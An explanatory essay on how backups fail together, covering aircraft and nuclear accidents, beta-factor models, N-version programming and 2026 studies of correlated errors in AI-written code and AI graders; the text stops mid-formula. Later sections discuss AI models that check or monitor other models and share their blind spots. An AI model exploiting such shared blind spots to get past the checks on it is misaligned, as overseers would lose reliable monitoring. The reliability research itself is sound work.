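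The same report suggests that the formula now leaves out the larger danger. In 19 of the 42 events, more than one engine lost power, most often from a shared cause such as birds, weather or empty fuel tanks. The FAA's later review of the data, *Continued Airworthiness Assessment Methodology* (2021), found that crew mistakes contributed most to severe events across all the jets and turboprops it covered, and that uncontained failures contributed less.

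The measured value of p can also be misleading. Defense Daily pointed out that crews on long-range flights sometimes reduce a troubled engine to idle instead of shutting it down. The engine keeps supplying electricity and cabin pressure, and the airline records fewer shutdowns. But a damaged engine may be more likely to break apart if it keeps running, in which case the practice would lower the recorded p while raising c.

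### Missing a danger and acting without one

An engine runs continuously, whereas many safety devices are meant to act only when a danger arises. Adding sensors to such a device can make it less likely to miss a danger but more likely to activate falsely, or the reverse. Engineers can calculate the size of each effect.

Suppose a device has three sensors that fail independently, and each misses 1% of real dangers and gives a false alarm on 1% of the occasions when nothing is wrong. If any one sensor can trigger the device, it misses a danger only when all three sensors do, which happens one time in a million. But any of the three can also trigger it by mistake, so the rate of false activations rises from 1% to 1 − 0.99³, or about 3%. If all three must agree, the device misses about 3% of dangers and activates falsely one time in a million.

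A common compromise is two-out-of-three voting, in which the device acts when at least two of three sensors report danger. The device misses a real danger or acts on a false alarm only if at least two sensors are wrong at once. Each of these mistakes has about a 0.03% chance of happening, by von Neumann's formula for a majority vote.

Whether the device does more good than harm depends on how often real danger arises and on how dangerous a false activation is. Suppose that danger arises on one flight in 10,000 and is always fatal unless the device acts. The last column of the table shows how many false activations would have to be fatal for the device to kill more people than it saved.

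| Arrangement | Dangers missed | False activations | Net harm if this share of false activations is fatal |
|---|---|---|---|
| One sensor | 1% | 1% | More than 1% |
| Three sensors, any one can act | 0.0001% | 3% | More than 0.3% |
| Three sensors, two must agree | 0.03% | 0.03% | More than 34% |
| Three sensors, all must agree | 3% | 0.0001% | Never |

The thresholds for one sensor and for any-of-three are low because safe flights far outnumber dangerous ones. In 10,000 flights, a device with one sensor saves an aircraft about once and activates falsely about 100 times. If two of those 100 false activations are fatal, the aircraft would be safer without the device. Adding two more sensors and letting any one of the three trigger the device makes it detect almost every real danger, but also makes it three times as likely to activate by mistake.

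In many systems, false activation is almost harmless because the machine has a safe state to go to. A reactor that shuts down unnecessarily stops producing electricity for a while, and a train whose emergency brake comes on by mistake arrives late. Engineers can make safety devices in these systems quick to act and tolerate false activations, provided that operators don't become so tired of them that they switch the device off. An aircraft in flight has no such safe state, because it cannot stop while somebody checks a sensor, and a movement that prevents a crash in one situation can cause one in another.

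### The Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing gave the 737 MAX larger engines than earlier 737s had and mounted them further forward. When the nose was already high, the new engines tended to push it higher, which could bring the aircraft closer to a stall. Boeing therefore added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), a flight-control function that automatically pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser on the tail.

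The aircraft had two sensors that measured the angle between the wings and the oncoming air, but MCAS used only one of them at a time. An early design also required a measurement of the forces on the aircraft to confirm the danger. Boeing dropped this requirement when it extended MCAS to flight at lower speeds, and also let MCAS move the stabiliser further.

In October 2018 a sensor on a Lion Air 737 MAX gave false readings shortly after take-off from Jakarta. MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down, and the pilots raised it each time until the aircraft hit the sea. In March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed after a similar sensor failure. The two accidents killed 346 people.

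Boeing had considered false activation during development. It assumed that pilots would recognize the problem within seconds and deal with it as they would any other runaway movement of the stabilizer, so it did not rate the hazard as catastrophic. In effect, Boeing assumed that only a very small share of false activations would be fatal, and a single sensor seemed good enough. But the pilots had to work out what was happening while the same sensor set off several other warnings, and most had never heard of MCAS.

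*The Resilience Premium*, an essay on the value of redundancy, describes MCAS as a safety layer that made the aircraft less reliable. That is hard to dispute for the original version, which was meant to help in a situation that airline pilots rarely meet, and whose false activations led to two crashes within two years of the 737 MAX entering service. But the essay overstates the problem when it says MCAS could override anything the crew did, because pilots could cut the power to the motor that moved the stabiliser. The Ethiopian crew did this, but the aircraft was flying so fast that they could not move the stabiliser back by hand.

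Boeing kept MCAS but changed when it acts. The revised version compares both sensors and stays off if they disagree, because a disagreement shows that something is wrong but not which sensor is right. MCAS is now more likely to be unavailable when it is needed, since a failure of either sensor can disable it. Boeing and the regulators accepted this because pilots can fly the aircraft without MCAS. The new version also acts only once each time the sensors report a high angle, and it cannot move the stabiliser too far for the pilots to raise the nose with the control column.

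## How a single cause disables several backups

Von Neumann's voting formula and the engine formula both assume that most failures are independent. A common-mode failure violates that assumption. The cause may be a storm, a mistake or a deliberate attack, but it can disable all the units only if they have something in common.

*Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems* (Hauge, Hoem et al., 2015), a study of safety equipment in the Norwegian oil and gas industry, calls this shared feature a coupling factor and distinguishes it from the root cause. For example, if sand flowing through a pipe wears out two similar valves, the sand is the root cause and the valves' shared position in the pipe is the coupling factor. Engineers can prevent the joint failure by removing either one, such as by filtering out the sand or using valves that wear differently.

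### Volcanic ash and seawater

On June 24, 1982, a British Airways Boeing 747 flew into a cloud of volcanic ash over the Indian Ocean. All four engines stopped within minutes, although the aircraft needed only one to keep flying. The engines were separate machines, but they all drew in the same ash-filled air. The engines restarted after the aircraft glided out of the cloud, and the crew landed safely in Jakarta.

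Using engines of four different designs might not have helped. Designers tend to agree about which conditions are normal, so the same abnormal conditions can make all their designs fail. Downer points out that a 20-pound swan will strain any engine built to withstand birds of up to four pounds.

On March 11, 2011, an earthquake cut off the outside electricity supply to the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear power station in Japan. The running reactors shut down and backup diesel generators started, as intended. Less than an hour later, a tsunami about 14 metres high flooded the site. Only one of the station's 13 generators still supplied power, and the cores of three reactors melted.

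Most of the generators were in basements. Two others were above the water and air-cooled, so they did not need the seawater pumps that the tsunami had wrecked. But the switchgear that connected them to the reactors was in a flooded basement. The generator that kept working, and kept two other reactors safe, was also air-cooled, and both it and its switchgear stayed dry.

### Three hydraulic systems in one tail

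The DC-10 airliner had three hydraulic systems to move its control surfaces. Each had its own pumps and fluid reservoirs, and the pumps drew on power sources of different designs. But all three systems had pipes in the tail, close to one of the engines.

On July 19, 1989, a spinning disk in the tail engine of United Airlines Flight 232 broke apart. Debris cut the pipes of two hydraulic systems, and the force of the break-up fractured a pipe in the third. The two engines on the wings still gave ample thrust, but the controls no longer worked. The pilots steered imprecisely by varying the power of those two engines and crash-landed at Sioux City, Iowa. Of the 296 people on board, 111 died.

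For the hydraulic systems, this was a common-mode failure, because the engine was an outside cause and no hydraulic system damaged another. But the engine is part of the aircraft, so for the aircraft as a whole it was a cascading failure, in which the failure of one part broke others.

An extra unit doesn't help when ash or a flood disables every unit. In a cascade it can do harm, because it can be the unit that starts the damage. This is why a third jet engine can make an aircraft less safe.

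Units can also affect each other through a shared supply. In August 2001 an Airbus A330 lost both engines over the Atlantic after a leak near the right engine drained the fuel that both needed. Hauge and colleagues describe a facility where several emergency valves closed too slowly during a fire. One hydraulic unit powered all the valves, and workers had recently overhauled it, probably leaving air in the pipes. Ideally, reliability engineers would include such a unit in their calculations as a separate part that can fail.

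### One mistake on three engines

On May 5, 1983, an Eastern Air Lines Lockheed L-1011 left Miami for the Bahamas with 172 people on board. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Eastern L-1011 Flight 855 Accident Report* (1984) traces the accident to a small magnetic plug in each engine's oil system. The plug collects metal particles, which are an early sign of engine trouble, so mechanics regularly remove it to check for them. Before this flight, they had fitted the plugs to all three engines without the rings that stop oil from leaking out.

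About 20 minutes into the flight, the oil pressure in one engine fell. The captain shut that engine down and turned back. Soon the oil gauges for all three engines read zero. The crew told air traffic control that the gauges were probably faulty, because the chance of all three engines losing their oil was "almost nil". The captain later put the odds at "one in millions". Five minutes after the radio call, a second engine failed, and the third failed five minutes later. The aircraft descended without power to about 4,000 feet before the crew restarted the engine the captain had shut down, and they landed using only that engine.

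The captain's odds would have been reasonable if the three leaks had been unrelated, but there had been plenty of warning that they might be related. The NTSB's *Safety Recommendation(s) A-84-8 and -9* (1984), a letter to the FAA, lists 12 earlier incidents, all since September 1981, in which the airline's engines of this type lost oil. In three of them, mechanics had left out all the sealing rings on one engine. The FAA's chief maintenance inspector for the airline knew about all 12 incidents, but he regarded each as one mechanic's mistake, and the airline responded by disciplining or retraining that mechanic. The inspector did not see that mechanics could make the same mistake on three engines at once that they had repeatedly made on single engines.

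### The same fault in both computers

The European Space Agency's Ariane 5 rocket broke up 39 seconds into its first flight, on June 4, 1996. Its guidance computer had an identical backup running the same software. The software produced a number too large for the computer to handle. Both computers shut down within a fraction of a second of each other, and the rocket then swerved to correct a course error that did not exist.

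The software came from Ariane 4, an earlier rocket whose flight path never produced such a large number. A second computer protects well against a part burning out, because the same part in the other computer will probably still work, but it could not protect against this fault, which was in both computers before launch. Programmers can write the backup's software separately, but they may still make the same mistakes.

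*Common-Mode Failures in Redundancy Systems* (Watson and Edwards, 1979) studied the nuclear, aviation and chemical industries and concluded that errors in design and maintenance were the main causes of common-mode failure. *CCF Parameter Estimations, 2020 Update* (Ma and Kvarfordt, 2022) found a similar pattern in American nuclear plants between 1997 and 2020, with design the most frequent cause and human error second. But among events that completely disabled every unit in a group, environmental causes were the most frequent by a narrow margin.

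### Backups that have already failed

A backup that sits idle can break without anyone noticing. Moisture or vibration may damage it, or it may have been faulty since it was installed. Downer gives the example of the Boeing 737's rudder control, which had two sliding parts, one that did most of the work and one in reserve. In 1995 the FAA warned that the reserve part could fail unnoticed, leaving the aircraft one failure away from disaster for long periods. Similarly, nobody discovered the closed valves at Three Mile Island until the backup pumps were needed.

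Regular tests limit how long such a fault can last. Suppose a standby pump breaks about once in ten years and staff test it once a year. The chance that it is broken is close to zero just after a test and rises to about 10% just before the next one, so it averages about 5%. Monthly tests would lower the average to about 0.4%.

Multiplying failure chances can also mislead when faults are independent but stay hidden until a test. If two pumps are each tested once a year and have a 10% chance (a) of breaking between tests, each has an average 5% chance of being broken at any given time. Multiplying 5% by 5% gives a 0.25% chance that both are broken. But if staff test both pumps on the same day, the average chance is a²/3, or 0.33%, because both pumps are most likely to be broken just before the next test. Testing them six months apart lowers the average to 5a²/24, or 0.21%.

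### The beta-factor model

Engineers often allow for common causes with a single number, β (beta), which is the share of a unit's failures that strike all the units together. If each unit fails with probability p, it fails alone with probability (1 − β)p and along with all the others with probability βp. The chance that all n units fail is then approximately

P ≈ ((1 − β)p)ⁿ + βp

Adding units quickly reduces the chance that every unit fails separately, but it doesn't change the chance of a common-mode failure.

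The table gives the results for units that each fail once in 1,000 uses.

| Units | Joint failures per million uses if independent | With β = 5% | With β = 12% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 2 | 1 | 51 | 121 |
| 3 | 0.001 | 50 | 120 |
| 4 | 0.000001 | 50 | 120 |

With β at 5%, two units fail together about five times in 100,000 uses, compared with once in a million if their failures were independent. A third unit makes almost no difference. Adding units can make the system at most 1/β times as reliable as a single unit, which is 20 times for a β of 5% and about eight times for 12%. Halving β nearly halves the risk for a pair, so it is usually more worthwhile than adding a third unit.

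In this model, a backup can help less than calculated, and it gives no benefit if β is 100%. The model assumes, rather than shows, that a backup never does net harm. P can never be higher than p because the formula has no term for failures that the extra unit introduces, such as an engine that explodes.

The model also assumes that a common cause always disables every unit. Hauge and colleagues point out that real events often disable only two or three units out of four. More detailed models allow for this, and their estimates of the benefit from a third unit are higher.

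### Measuring β

Hauge and colleagues estimated β by reviewing about 12,000 maintenance records from six oil and gas installations, together with staff who worked there. They looked for dangerous faults that automatic checks had missed. They counted a common-cause event when several items of the same kind had failed for the same reason at about the same time. For every type of equipment, their estimate of β was at least twice the figure in a 2013 industry handbook.

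| Equipment | Dangerous hidden failures | Of these, in common-cause events | β in the 2013 handbook | New β |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shutdown valves | 279 | 68 | 5% | 12% |
| Blowdown valves | 73 | 17 | 5% | 12% |
| Pressure safety valves | 148 | 32 | 5% | 11% |
| Fire dampers | 44 | 23 | 5% | 20% |
| Gas detectors | 74 | 20 | 7% | 15% |
| Fire detectors | 65 | 19 | 7% | 15% |
| Process transmitters | 112 | 32 | 6% | 15% |

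These estimates depend heavily on how the events are counted. The liquid-level sensors had 54 dangerous failures. Of these, 41 happened singly and 13 in three common-cause events, which disabled nine, two and two sensors. Dividing 13 by 54 gives a β of 24%. But β is often used for pairs, so another method counts each common-cause event as only two failures. That makes six shared failures out of 47, or 13%. A third method, which assumes that the sensors were in groups of nine, gives 18%.

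The records also did not show which items were backups for each other, so two valves that failed together in different parts of a plant counted as a common-cause event even if neither could do the other's job. This may have made β too high for true backups. However, the study was meant to exclude cascading failures, so β does not cover every way backups can fail together.

American nuclear plants have lower figures. Ma and Kvarfordt report that when at least one unit in a pair failed, both failed about 2% of the time between 1997 and 2015. The figure from 1991 to 2005 was 4%. These are percentages of failure events, whereas β is a percentage of failed units. If two of 100 events disable both units, 102 units fail in total, four of them in pairs, so the recent figure corresponds to a β of about 4%.

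The figure varies widely around the average. For the moving screens that keep debris out of a plant's cooling water, it was 15% when extreme conditions, such as a surge of debris, blocked them. Such conditions affect every screen at an intake at once.

The nuclear data also suggest that a third unit is more useful than the beta-factor model implies. In groups of three, about 1.4% of events disabled exactly two units and about 0.5% disabled all three. On these figures, adding a third unit to a pair would cut the chance of losing every unit by about two-thirds. That estimate is rough because the analysts partly derived the figures for one group size from events in groups of another size.

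Common-cause events in these plants fell from about 33 a year in 1997–2001 to about three a year in 2017–2020. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) warn in *Common-Cause Failure Parameter Estimates with Causal Alpha Factor Model, Component-Specific Priors* that this decline makes common-cause failure parameters harder to estimate. With so few events, the estimate for a particular type of pump may depend mostly on data from other equipment.

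Designers without their own failure records can estimate β with a checklist. The one in the international standard IEC 61508 has about 40 yes-or-no questions on topics such as separation and staff training, and it gives a β of 1 to 10% for sensors and valves. Hauge and colleagues consider even 10% too low for some equipment. They also criticize the scoring as insensitive, because a designer can move backup units further apart without changing the resulting β.

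### Keeping backups apart

The most direct remedy is to put backups in different places. Aircraft manufacturers do this partly through zonal safety analysis. They divide the aircraft into zones and examine what could go wrong in each, such as a burst pipe, an overheated wire or flying engine debris, and what else it could damage. If all copies of a data cable run through an area that engine debris could hit, the manufacturer should reroute at least one. The DC-10's hydraulic pipes had this kind of weakness, and after the Sioux City crash McDonnell Douglas added a valve to keep fluid in one of the systems if its pipes broke in the tail.

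Zonal analysis works only for dangers that somebody thinks of, and engineers can disagree about how much separation is enough. When Boeing sought approval for the 747-400, American and European regulators had identically worded rules about keeping backup wiring apart. The Europeans interpreted theirs more strictly and made Boeing redesign the wiring late in the process. As a result, Downer notes, two versions of the aircraft exist. Separating systems inside an aircraft also does not protect them from an ash cloud that surrounds the whole aircraft.

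Engineers can also use backups that work on different principles. An aircraft can measure its altitude by air pressure, radar and satellite navigation, and a fault in one method often leaves the others unaffected. But violent shaking or moisture can damage instruments of any kind. Hauge and colleagues point out that when a system uses several kinds of equipment, technicians work on each kind less often, so they become less familiar with it and may make more mistakes.

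Staggered maintenance makes it harder for one mistake to reach every unit. Airlines that fly twin-engine aircraft on long ocean routes must generally avoid having the same mechanic do the same job on both engines during one visit. If the engines are serviced on different days, a mistake on one may also show up before anyone repeats it on the other. But separate mechanics can still follow the same faulty instructions, and staggering only helps if someone looks for the cause of the first fault. In the oil and gas records, staff often simply replaced a failed detector with another of the same type, or greased a stuck valve without finding out why it had stuck.

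Operators can test for joint failure directly, for instance by cutting off a plant's normal power and checking whether all the backup generators start. These tests are good at exposing a serious shared fault, but engineers would need about 300,000 of them without a joint failure to be 95% confident that two units fail together less than once in 100,000 uses. Records from many plants can provide more evidence, but those plants may differ in the features that link their backups.

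### When people rely on the wrong number

In most of these accidents, the backups were useless but did not cause the danger. The ash that stopped all four of the 747's engines would have stopped two just as easily. Backups that share a weakness still usually prevent accidents over a system's life, because many failures affect only one unit.

The harm can be more serious when people believe the calculation that ignores common causes and stop preparing for several systems to fail at once. Downer reports that airlines taught pilots to treat signs of a four-engine failure on a 747 as an instrument fault, and gave DC-10 crews no training for losing all three hydraulic systems. Under safety guidelines issued in Japan in 1990, nuclear designers did not need to plan for a long loss of all alternating-current power, on the grounds that workers could be relied on to repair the power lines or backup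 generators.

This can make a useful backup harmful overall. Suppose a plant has one safety unit that fails once in 1,000 uses, and a manual procedure that catches 99% of those failures. Accidents then happen ten times in a million uses. The managers install a second unit, calculate that both will fail only once in a million uses, and drop the procedure to save money. If β is 5%, accidents now happen about 51 times in a million uses, five times as often as before. If the managers had kept the procedure and it still worked as well, the second unit would have reduced accidents to about one in two million uses.

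## Whether different software and AI models fail independently

Ariane 5's backup computer could not save the rocket because it ran the same software as the main one. N-version programming is meant to prevent this kind of failure. Several teams each write a version of the program from the same specification, without consulting each other. All the versions run on the same inputs, and the system uses the answer that most of them give. The method relies on design diversity, the practice of building units that do the same job in different ways in the hope that they will not fail together.

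Engineers were already using the idea in the 1980s. Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), describe two separately written programs that controlled the slats and flaps on the wings of the Airbus A310. If their outputs differed too much, the system disconnected, and the crew could fly on safely using backup procedures. On railways around Gothenburg, signals turned red whenever two programs disagreed. Two versions are enough when a disagreement can trigger a safe state, but a system that has to keep working needs a third version to settle the disagreement.

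Supporters also hoped to save money on testing. If two versions rarely made the same mistake, engineers could run both on a large number of test cases and treat matching answers as correct. Some argued that each version could be less reliable than a single program would have to be, and someone suggested buying versions by mail from hobbyist programmers. These savings are safe only if the versions fail independently, because when two versions share a mistake, their answers match and the test does not reveal it.

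### Twenty-seven programs and a million tests

To test whether versions fail independently, Knight and Leveson had 27 students at two American universities each write a version of the same program. It was part of a simple anti-missile system that examined radar reflections and decided whether to launch an interceptor. The students agreed not to discuss the work with each other. Each version had to pass 200 random tests before it entered the experiment. The researchers then ran all 27 on the same million inputs and compared the results with those of another program, which had already been through several million tests. A version failed a test if any of its 241 outputs was wrong.

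Each version was very reliable on its own. Six never failed, the worst failed on fewer than 1% of inputs, and the average version failed about 700 times in the million tests. If the versions had failed independently at those rates, two or more would have failed together in about 127 tests, but this happened in 1,255. On two inputs, eight versions failed at once. The difference between 127 and 1,255 is about 100 standard deviations, far too large to be chance.

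The gap was not due to copying or a badly written specification either. Knight and Leveson found that every fault shared by several programs involved students from both universities. Four programmers compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which makes no difference in exact arithmetic but gives wrong answers when a computer rounds its numbers. More than one programmer checked whether three points lay on a straight line by looking for an angle of zero, and forgot that 180 degrees also means a straight line. Even the programmer with the most professional experience of similar systems wrote a version with several shared faults.

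Voting among three versions would still have made failures roughly 19 times rarer. Based on the published counts, a single version failed about 700 times in a million tests, while two or more members of a group of three would have failed together about 37 times, averaged over all 2,925 possible groups. If the versions had failed independently, there would have been only about one such joint failure. In the beta-factor model, an average pair of versions had a β of about 2%, lower than the figures for most of the pumps, valves and detectors in the previous section.

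Even the figure of 37 may be too pessimistic for a system with a safe state. The experiment counted two versions as failing together even when they gave different wrong answers, a failure that comparing the answers would have exposed.

Knight and Leveson's result applied to one problem, the programs were at most about 1,000 lines long, and most of the programmers had little professional experience. The two researchers concluded only that N-version programming might be less reliable than the theory of independent failures predicts, not that it was useless. They advised against relying on it in systems where lives were at stake until there was more evidence. Some of the method's supporters attacked the experiment anyway. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused them of making inaccurate statements about it.

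### Why programmers who never meet make the same mistakes

In *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, Eckhardt and Lee (1985) at NASA had already explained how separately written programs could fail together. Some inputs are harder to handle correctly than others, and if one programmer gets an input wrong, another is likely to as well.

Let θ(x) be the share of all the programs that programmers might write that fail on input x. If an engineer picks two versions at random, both fail on that input with probability θ(x)². Averaging over all the inputs the system receives gives

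P(both fail) = E[θ²] = E[θ]² + Var(θ)

E[θ] is the chance that one random version fails on a random input, so E[θ]² is the chance that two versions would both fail if their failures were independent. Var(θ) is the variance in difficulty across inputs. It is zero only if every input is equally difficult, which is very unlikely for a real program. Joint failures are therefore more common than they would be if versions failed independently, even if the programmers work in complete isolation.

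Suppose that 1% of inputs each cause half of all versions to fail, and that the rest cause no failures. A randomly chosen version then fails on 0.5% of inputs. If two such versions failed independently, they would fail together with probability 0.005 × 0.005, or 25 in a million. But the same inputs are difficult for both versions, and on each of those inputs both fail a quarter of the time. The true probability is therefore 0.01 × 0.25, or 2,500 in a million, which is 100 times as high.

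How much extra versions help in this example depends on how the system uses them. If one correct answer is enough to prevent an accident, a pair fails half as often as a single version. But a majority vote among three versions fails as often as a single version, because on a difficult input each version is as likely to be wrong as right, and so is the majority.

Voting can even make a system less reliable overall. If 60% of versions fail on each difficult input, instead of half, a single version fails on 60% of these inputs and a vote of three fails on about 65%. With more versions, the figure approaches 100%, because the wrong answers nearly always win the vote. Eckhardt and Lee thought such a case highly unlikely. They proved that voting does no harm on average as long as no input makes more than half of all versions fail.

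They also calculated how many versions a designer might need. In one of their examples, a single version fails twice in 10,000 runs, and even the most difficult inputs cause only one version in ten to fail. If failures were independent, five versions would bring the failure rate of the vote below one in a billion. With the varying difficulty they assumed, it would take 17. In another example, where a few inputs cause most versions to fail, seven versions work best, and adding more makes the system slightly less reliable, though still more reliable than a single version. These figures are illustrations, since nobody had measured θ for real software.

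The formula is an average over all possible pairs. A particular pair might never fail together, but that is hard to verify. In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, Butler and Finelli argue that no experiment can justify assuming independence at the very low failure rates that critical systems need. The same obstacle led regulators to multiply failure rates.

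### Choosing methods with different weaknesses

Bev Littlewood and Douglas Miller extended the theory to teams that deliberately work in different ways, for example by using different algorithms. Let θ_A(x) be the share of programs written by method A that fail on input x, and θ_B(x) the share for method B. One version of each kind will fail together with probability

E[θ_A] × E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

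The covariance at the end is positive if the same inputs tend to be difficult for both methods, and negative if inputs that are difficult for one tend to be easy for the other. A variance cannot be negative, so two random versions written by the same method cannot do better than independence on average, although versions written by different methods can, at least in principle.

Suppose 1% of inputs defeat half of the programs written by method A, and a different 1% defeat half of those written by method B. A program written by method A and one written by method B would never both fail on the same input, whereas if their failures were independent, they would both fail on 25 inputs in a million. To choose methods that complement each other in this way, a designer has to know which inputs tend to defeat programs written by each method. Giving the teams different programming languages or offices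 does not guarantee that their programs will fail on different inputs, because both teams may still face the same difficult piece of geometry.

*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) applies the result to AI models that write software and models that check it. Two separate companies may build on the same AI model, or train their models on the same public code, and so miss the same flaws. Ghanem expects more independence from checks that work on other principles, such as mathematical proof or conventional programs that search code for known kinds of error, though only for the types of flaw they cover. None of these checks can show whether the specification itself is right.

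### Programs written by AI

N-version programming has remained rare because paying several teams to write the same program is expensive. AI has removed much of that cost, and in 2026 researchers returned to the question of whether the versions fail independently.

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the 1986 experiment with coding agents, which are AI systems that write and test programs with little supervision. They gave the original anti-missile specification to 69 combinations of coding tool, AI model and programming language. Of the resulting programs, 48 passed the 200 entry tests. They ran these 48 on a million random inputs and counted failures the same way Knight and Leveson had.

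The table compares the two experiments, and all its figures are for one million tests. The 1986 figures for three-version votes, and both predictions for such votes, were calculated from the published failure counts.

| | 27 versions by students (1986) | 48 versions by coding agents (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Average failures of one version | 702 | 387 |
| Tests in which two or more versions fail, if independent | 127 | 115 |
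| Tests in which two or more versions failed | 1,255 | 429 |
| Average failures of a three-version vote, if independent | 1 | 0.3 |
| Average failures of a three-version vote | 37 | 131 |

A three-version vote made failures only three times rarer for the AI versions, whereas it would have made them 19 times rarer for the students' programs in 1986. Yet the AI versions look more independent by another measure, because their joint failures were about four times as common as predicted, compared with ten times for the students' programs.

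The number of joint failures is misleading because each input counts once, whether two versions fail on it or twenty. Many of the AI programs failed on the same inputs. There were 419 joint failures in each of Python, Rust and Pascal, but only 429 across all three languages together, so nearly all of them must have been on the same inputs in every language.

Most of the shared failures came from one mistake. The program has to decide whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many versions calculated the circle that passes through all three points, but if the points are nearly in a line, that circle is much larger than the smallest one that contains them. Ron and colleagues attribute most of the shared failures to parts of the specification that were difficult or ambiguous. This mistake seems due more to difficulty than to ambiguity, since the question has only one correct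 answer.

The researchers call their result the strongest evidence so far that N-version programming with coding agents is useful, and it is good evidence that voting helped on this problem. Of the 17,296 possible groups of three, 68% never failed, compared with 56% of single versions, and no group failed more than 419 times. But much of the gain came from outvoting one bad program, which failed 10,469 times and accounted for more than half of all failures. Without it, single versions would have averaged about 173 failures, not far above the average of 131 for groups of three. More testing might have removed that program at less cost than running three versions permanently.

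A larger study, *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026), found less favourable results. It used 224 programming-contest problems chosen to be neither trivial nor too hard. Twelve AI models wrote solutions in five languages and with three styles of instruction. The researchers discarded any program that failed three basic tests, then simulated votes among the rest. A vote succeeded on a problem only if the majority passed every test.

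Voting raised the average success rate from 88% to 90% with three versions, and to 91% with five. The researchers calculated the gain voting would have produced if the same programs had failed independently, then divided the actual gain by it. A ratio of 1 would mean that the two gains were equal.

| Versions in the vote | Share of the promised gain, all combinations | Same model | Same language | Same style of instruction |
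|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three | 0.43 | 0.27 | 0.37 | 0.41 |
| Five | 0.44 | 0.24 | 0.37 | 0.42 |

Using different models mattered most. The share was 0.44 when at least two of the versions came from different models, and about 0.25 when all came from the same model. The best pair of models, GPT-OSS and Gemini 2.0 Flash, reached 0.69 with five versions. Telling a model to be creative made almost no difference.

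One pair of weaker models had a negative score, meaning that a vote among five of their programs did worse than an average program. This is the harm that Eckhardt and Lee had described, though it was measured in only this pair. No combination beat the best single model, GPT-OSS, which succeeded 98% of the time alone. A vote that combined its programs with those of the next-best partner succeeded 97% of the time. A developer who already knows which model is best may therefore gain nothing by adding others.

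The researchers also read about 650 faulty programs to see why they failed. On one problem, 34 programs failed in 16 different patterns, but most used the same faulty rule of thumb, which relied on the overall size of a grid and ignored how the values were arranged in it. Programs that appear to fail differently in tests may therefore share a weakness that another set of inputs would reveal. Failures also overlapped more on extreme inputs, such as the largest allowed numbers, than on ordinary ones.

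Nogueira and colleagues did not test the largest models, and they used contest problems, which are smaller and clearer than most real software. They argue that their results are a best case for independence, because unclear requirements would lead the versions to share more mistakes. Both 2026 studies measured accidental failures, but an attacker could search for inputs that defeat every version.

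### AI models that check other models

Developers increasingly use one AI model to check another, for example by grading its answers, selecting its training data or monitoring its actions. The checker is a kind of backup, and its value depends on how often both models are wrong on the same cases.

Ghanem suggests measuring this by comparing the share of the first model's own flaws that the checker misses with the share it misses among flaws from an unrelated source. If it misses 30% of the first kind and 10% of the second, the ratio is three, so an estimate based on unrelated flaws would understate the danger threefold. Nobody has yet measured this directly for systems in which AI models write, defend and test the same software, but several studies have measured how often models share errors.

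*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions with four options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Random choice among the three wrong options would give 33%. On another set of questions, most with ten options, 349 models agreed on 42% of their joint errors, compared with 13% for random choice. Models from the same company agreed more often, but two models from different companies, with no publicly known connection, gave the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions they both got wrong.

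Random choice is a low standard because some wrong answers are more tempting than others, so human test-takers would also agree more than a third of the time. A mistake in the answer key would also make two good models appear to share an error. Still, a model that tends to make the same mistakes as another is a poor checker of it, whatever the reason. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to grade the others, it overrated models less accurate than itself because it marked their shared mistakes as correct.

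More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. Goel and colleagues (2025) found the same with another measure, which adjusts for accuracy and accounts for how likely a model was to give each answer. If the trend continues, a developer who replaces a checker with a better one will face fewer errors, but the new checker will catch a smaller share of those that remain.

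In the programming study by Nogueira and colleagues, however, the failures of stronger models overlapped less with those of other models. The two findings may not conflict, because Kim and colleagues checked whether two models gave the same wrong answer when both had failed, whereas Nogueira and colleagues checked whether two faulty programs failed on the same tests. Which pattern applies to a particular checker probably depends on the task.

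#### Judges with different designs

Kim and colleagues compared models that all generate text. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, tested whether a different design would produce different errors. In September and October 2026, they compared ordinary AI models with two "decision models", Jev and Perplexity's Decider, which choose from a fixed list of answers and report how confident they are, but write no explanation. All the models graded the same 5,003 essays, chemistry answers, chatbot replies and other items, which people had already graded.

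The errors were very similar. The researchers took 84 of Jev's most confident mistakes and checked how three ordinary models had graded the same items. The other judges gave the same wrong answer in 242 of 252 verdicts, or 96%. If the errors had been independent, the expected share would have been about 50%, even after allowing for each judge's general tendency to mark too low or too high. For the Decider, the share was 87%, compared with an expected 48%.

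This left little room for the judges to correct each other. The researchers simulated a system in which a decision model graded the items it was confident about and passed the rest to an ordinary model. Even when they chose the confidence cut-off with hindsight, the combination was at most 2.7 percentage points more accurate than the best single judge, as long as the second judge came from the same inexpensive class of models. Pooling the verdicts of several judges gave no clear improvement over the best one. The combinations did save money, often costing less than half as much as the best ordinary judge.

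Some of the answers counted as mistakes may not be wrong. Among the items that several people had graded, Jev got 72 confidently wrong, and the human graders had disagreed with each other about 62 of those. The judges' instructions may also have left out conventions that the human graders followed. The results therefore show that the AI judges resemble each other more than they resemble people, but do not fully separate shared errors from reasonable differences of opinion.

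#### When two models accept the same false claim

True-or-false questions avoid much of that problem. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, had 15 models judge the same claims in five sets of data. They called it a false agreement when two models both accepted a false claim. If the models accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and their errors have correlation ρ, false agreement happens at the rate

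p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

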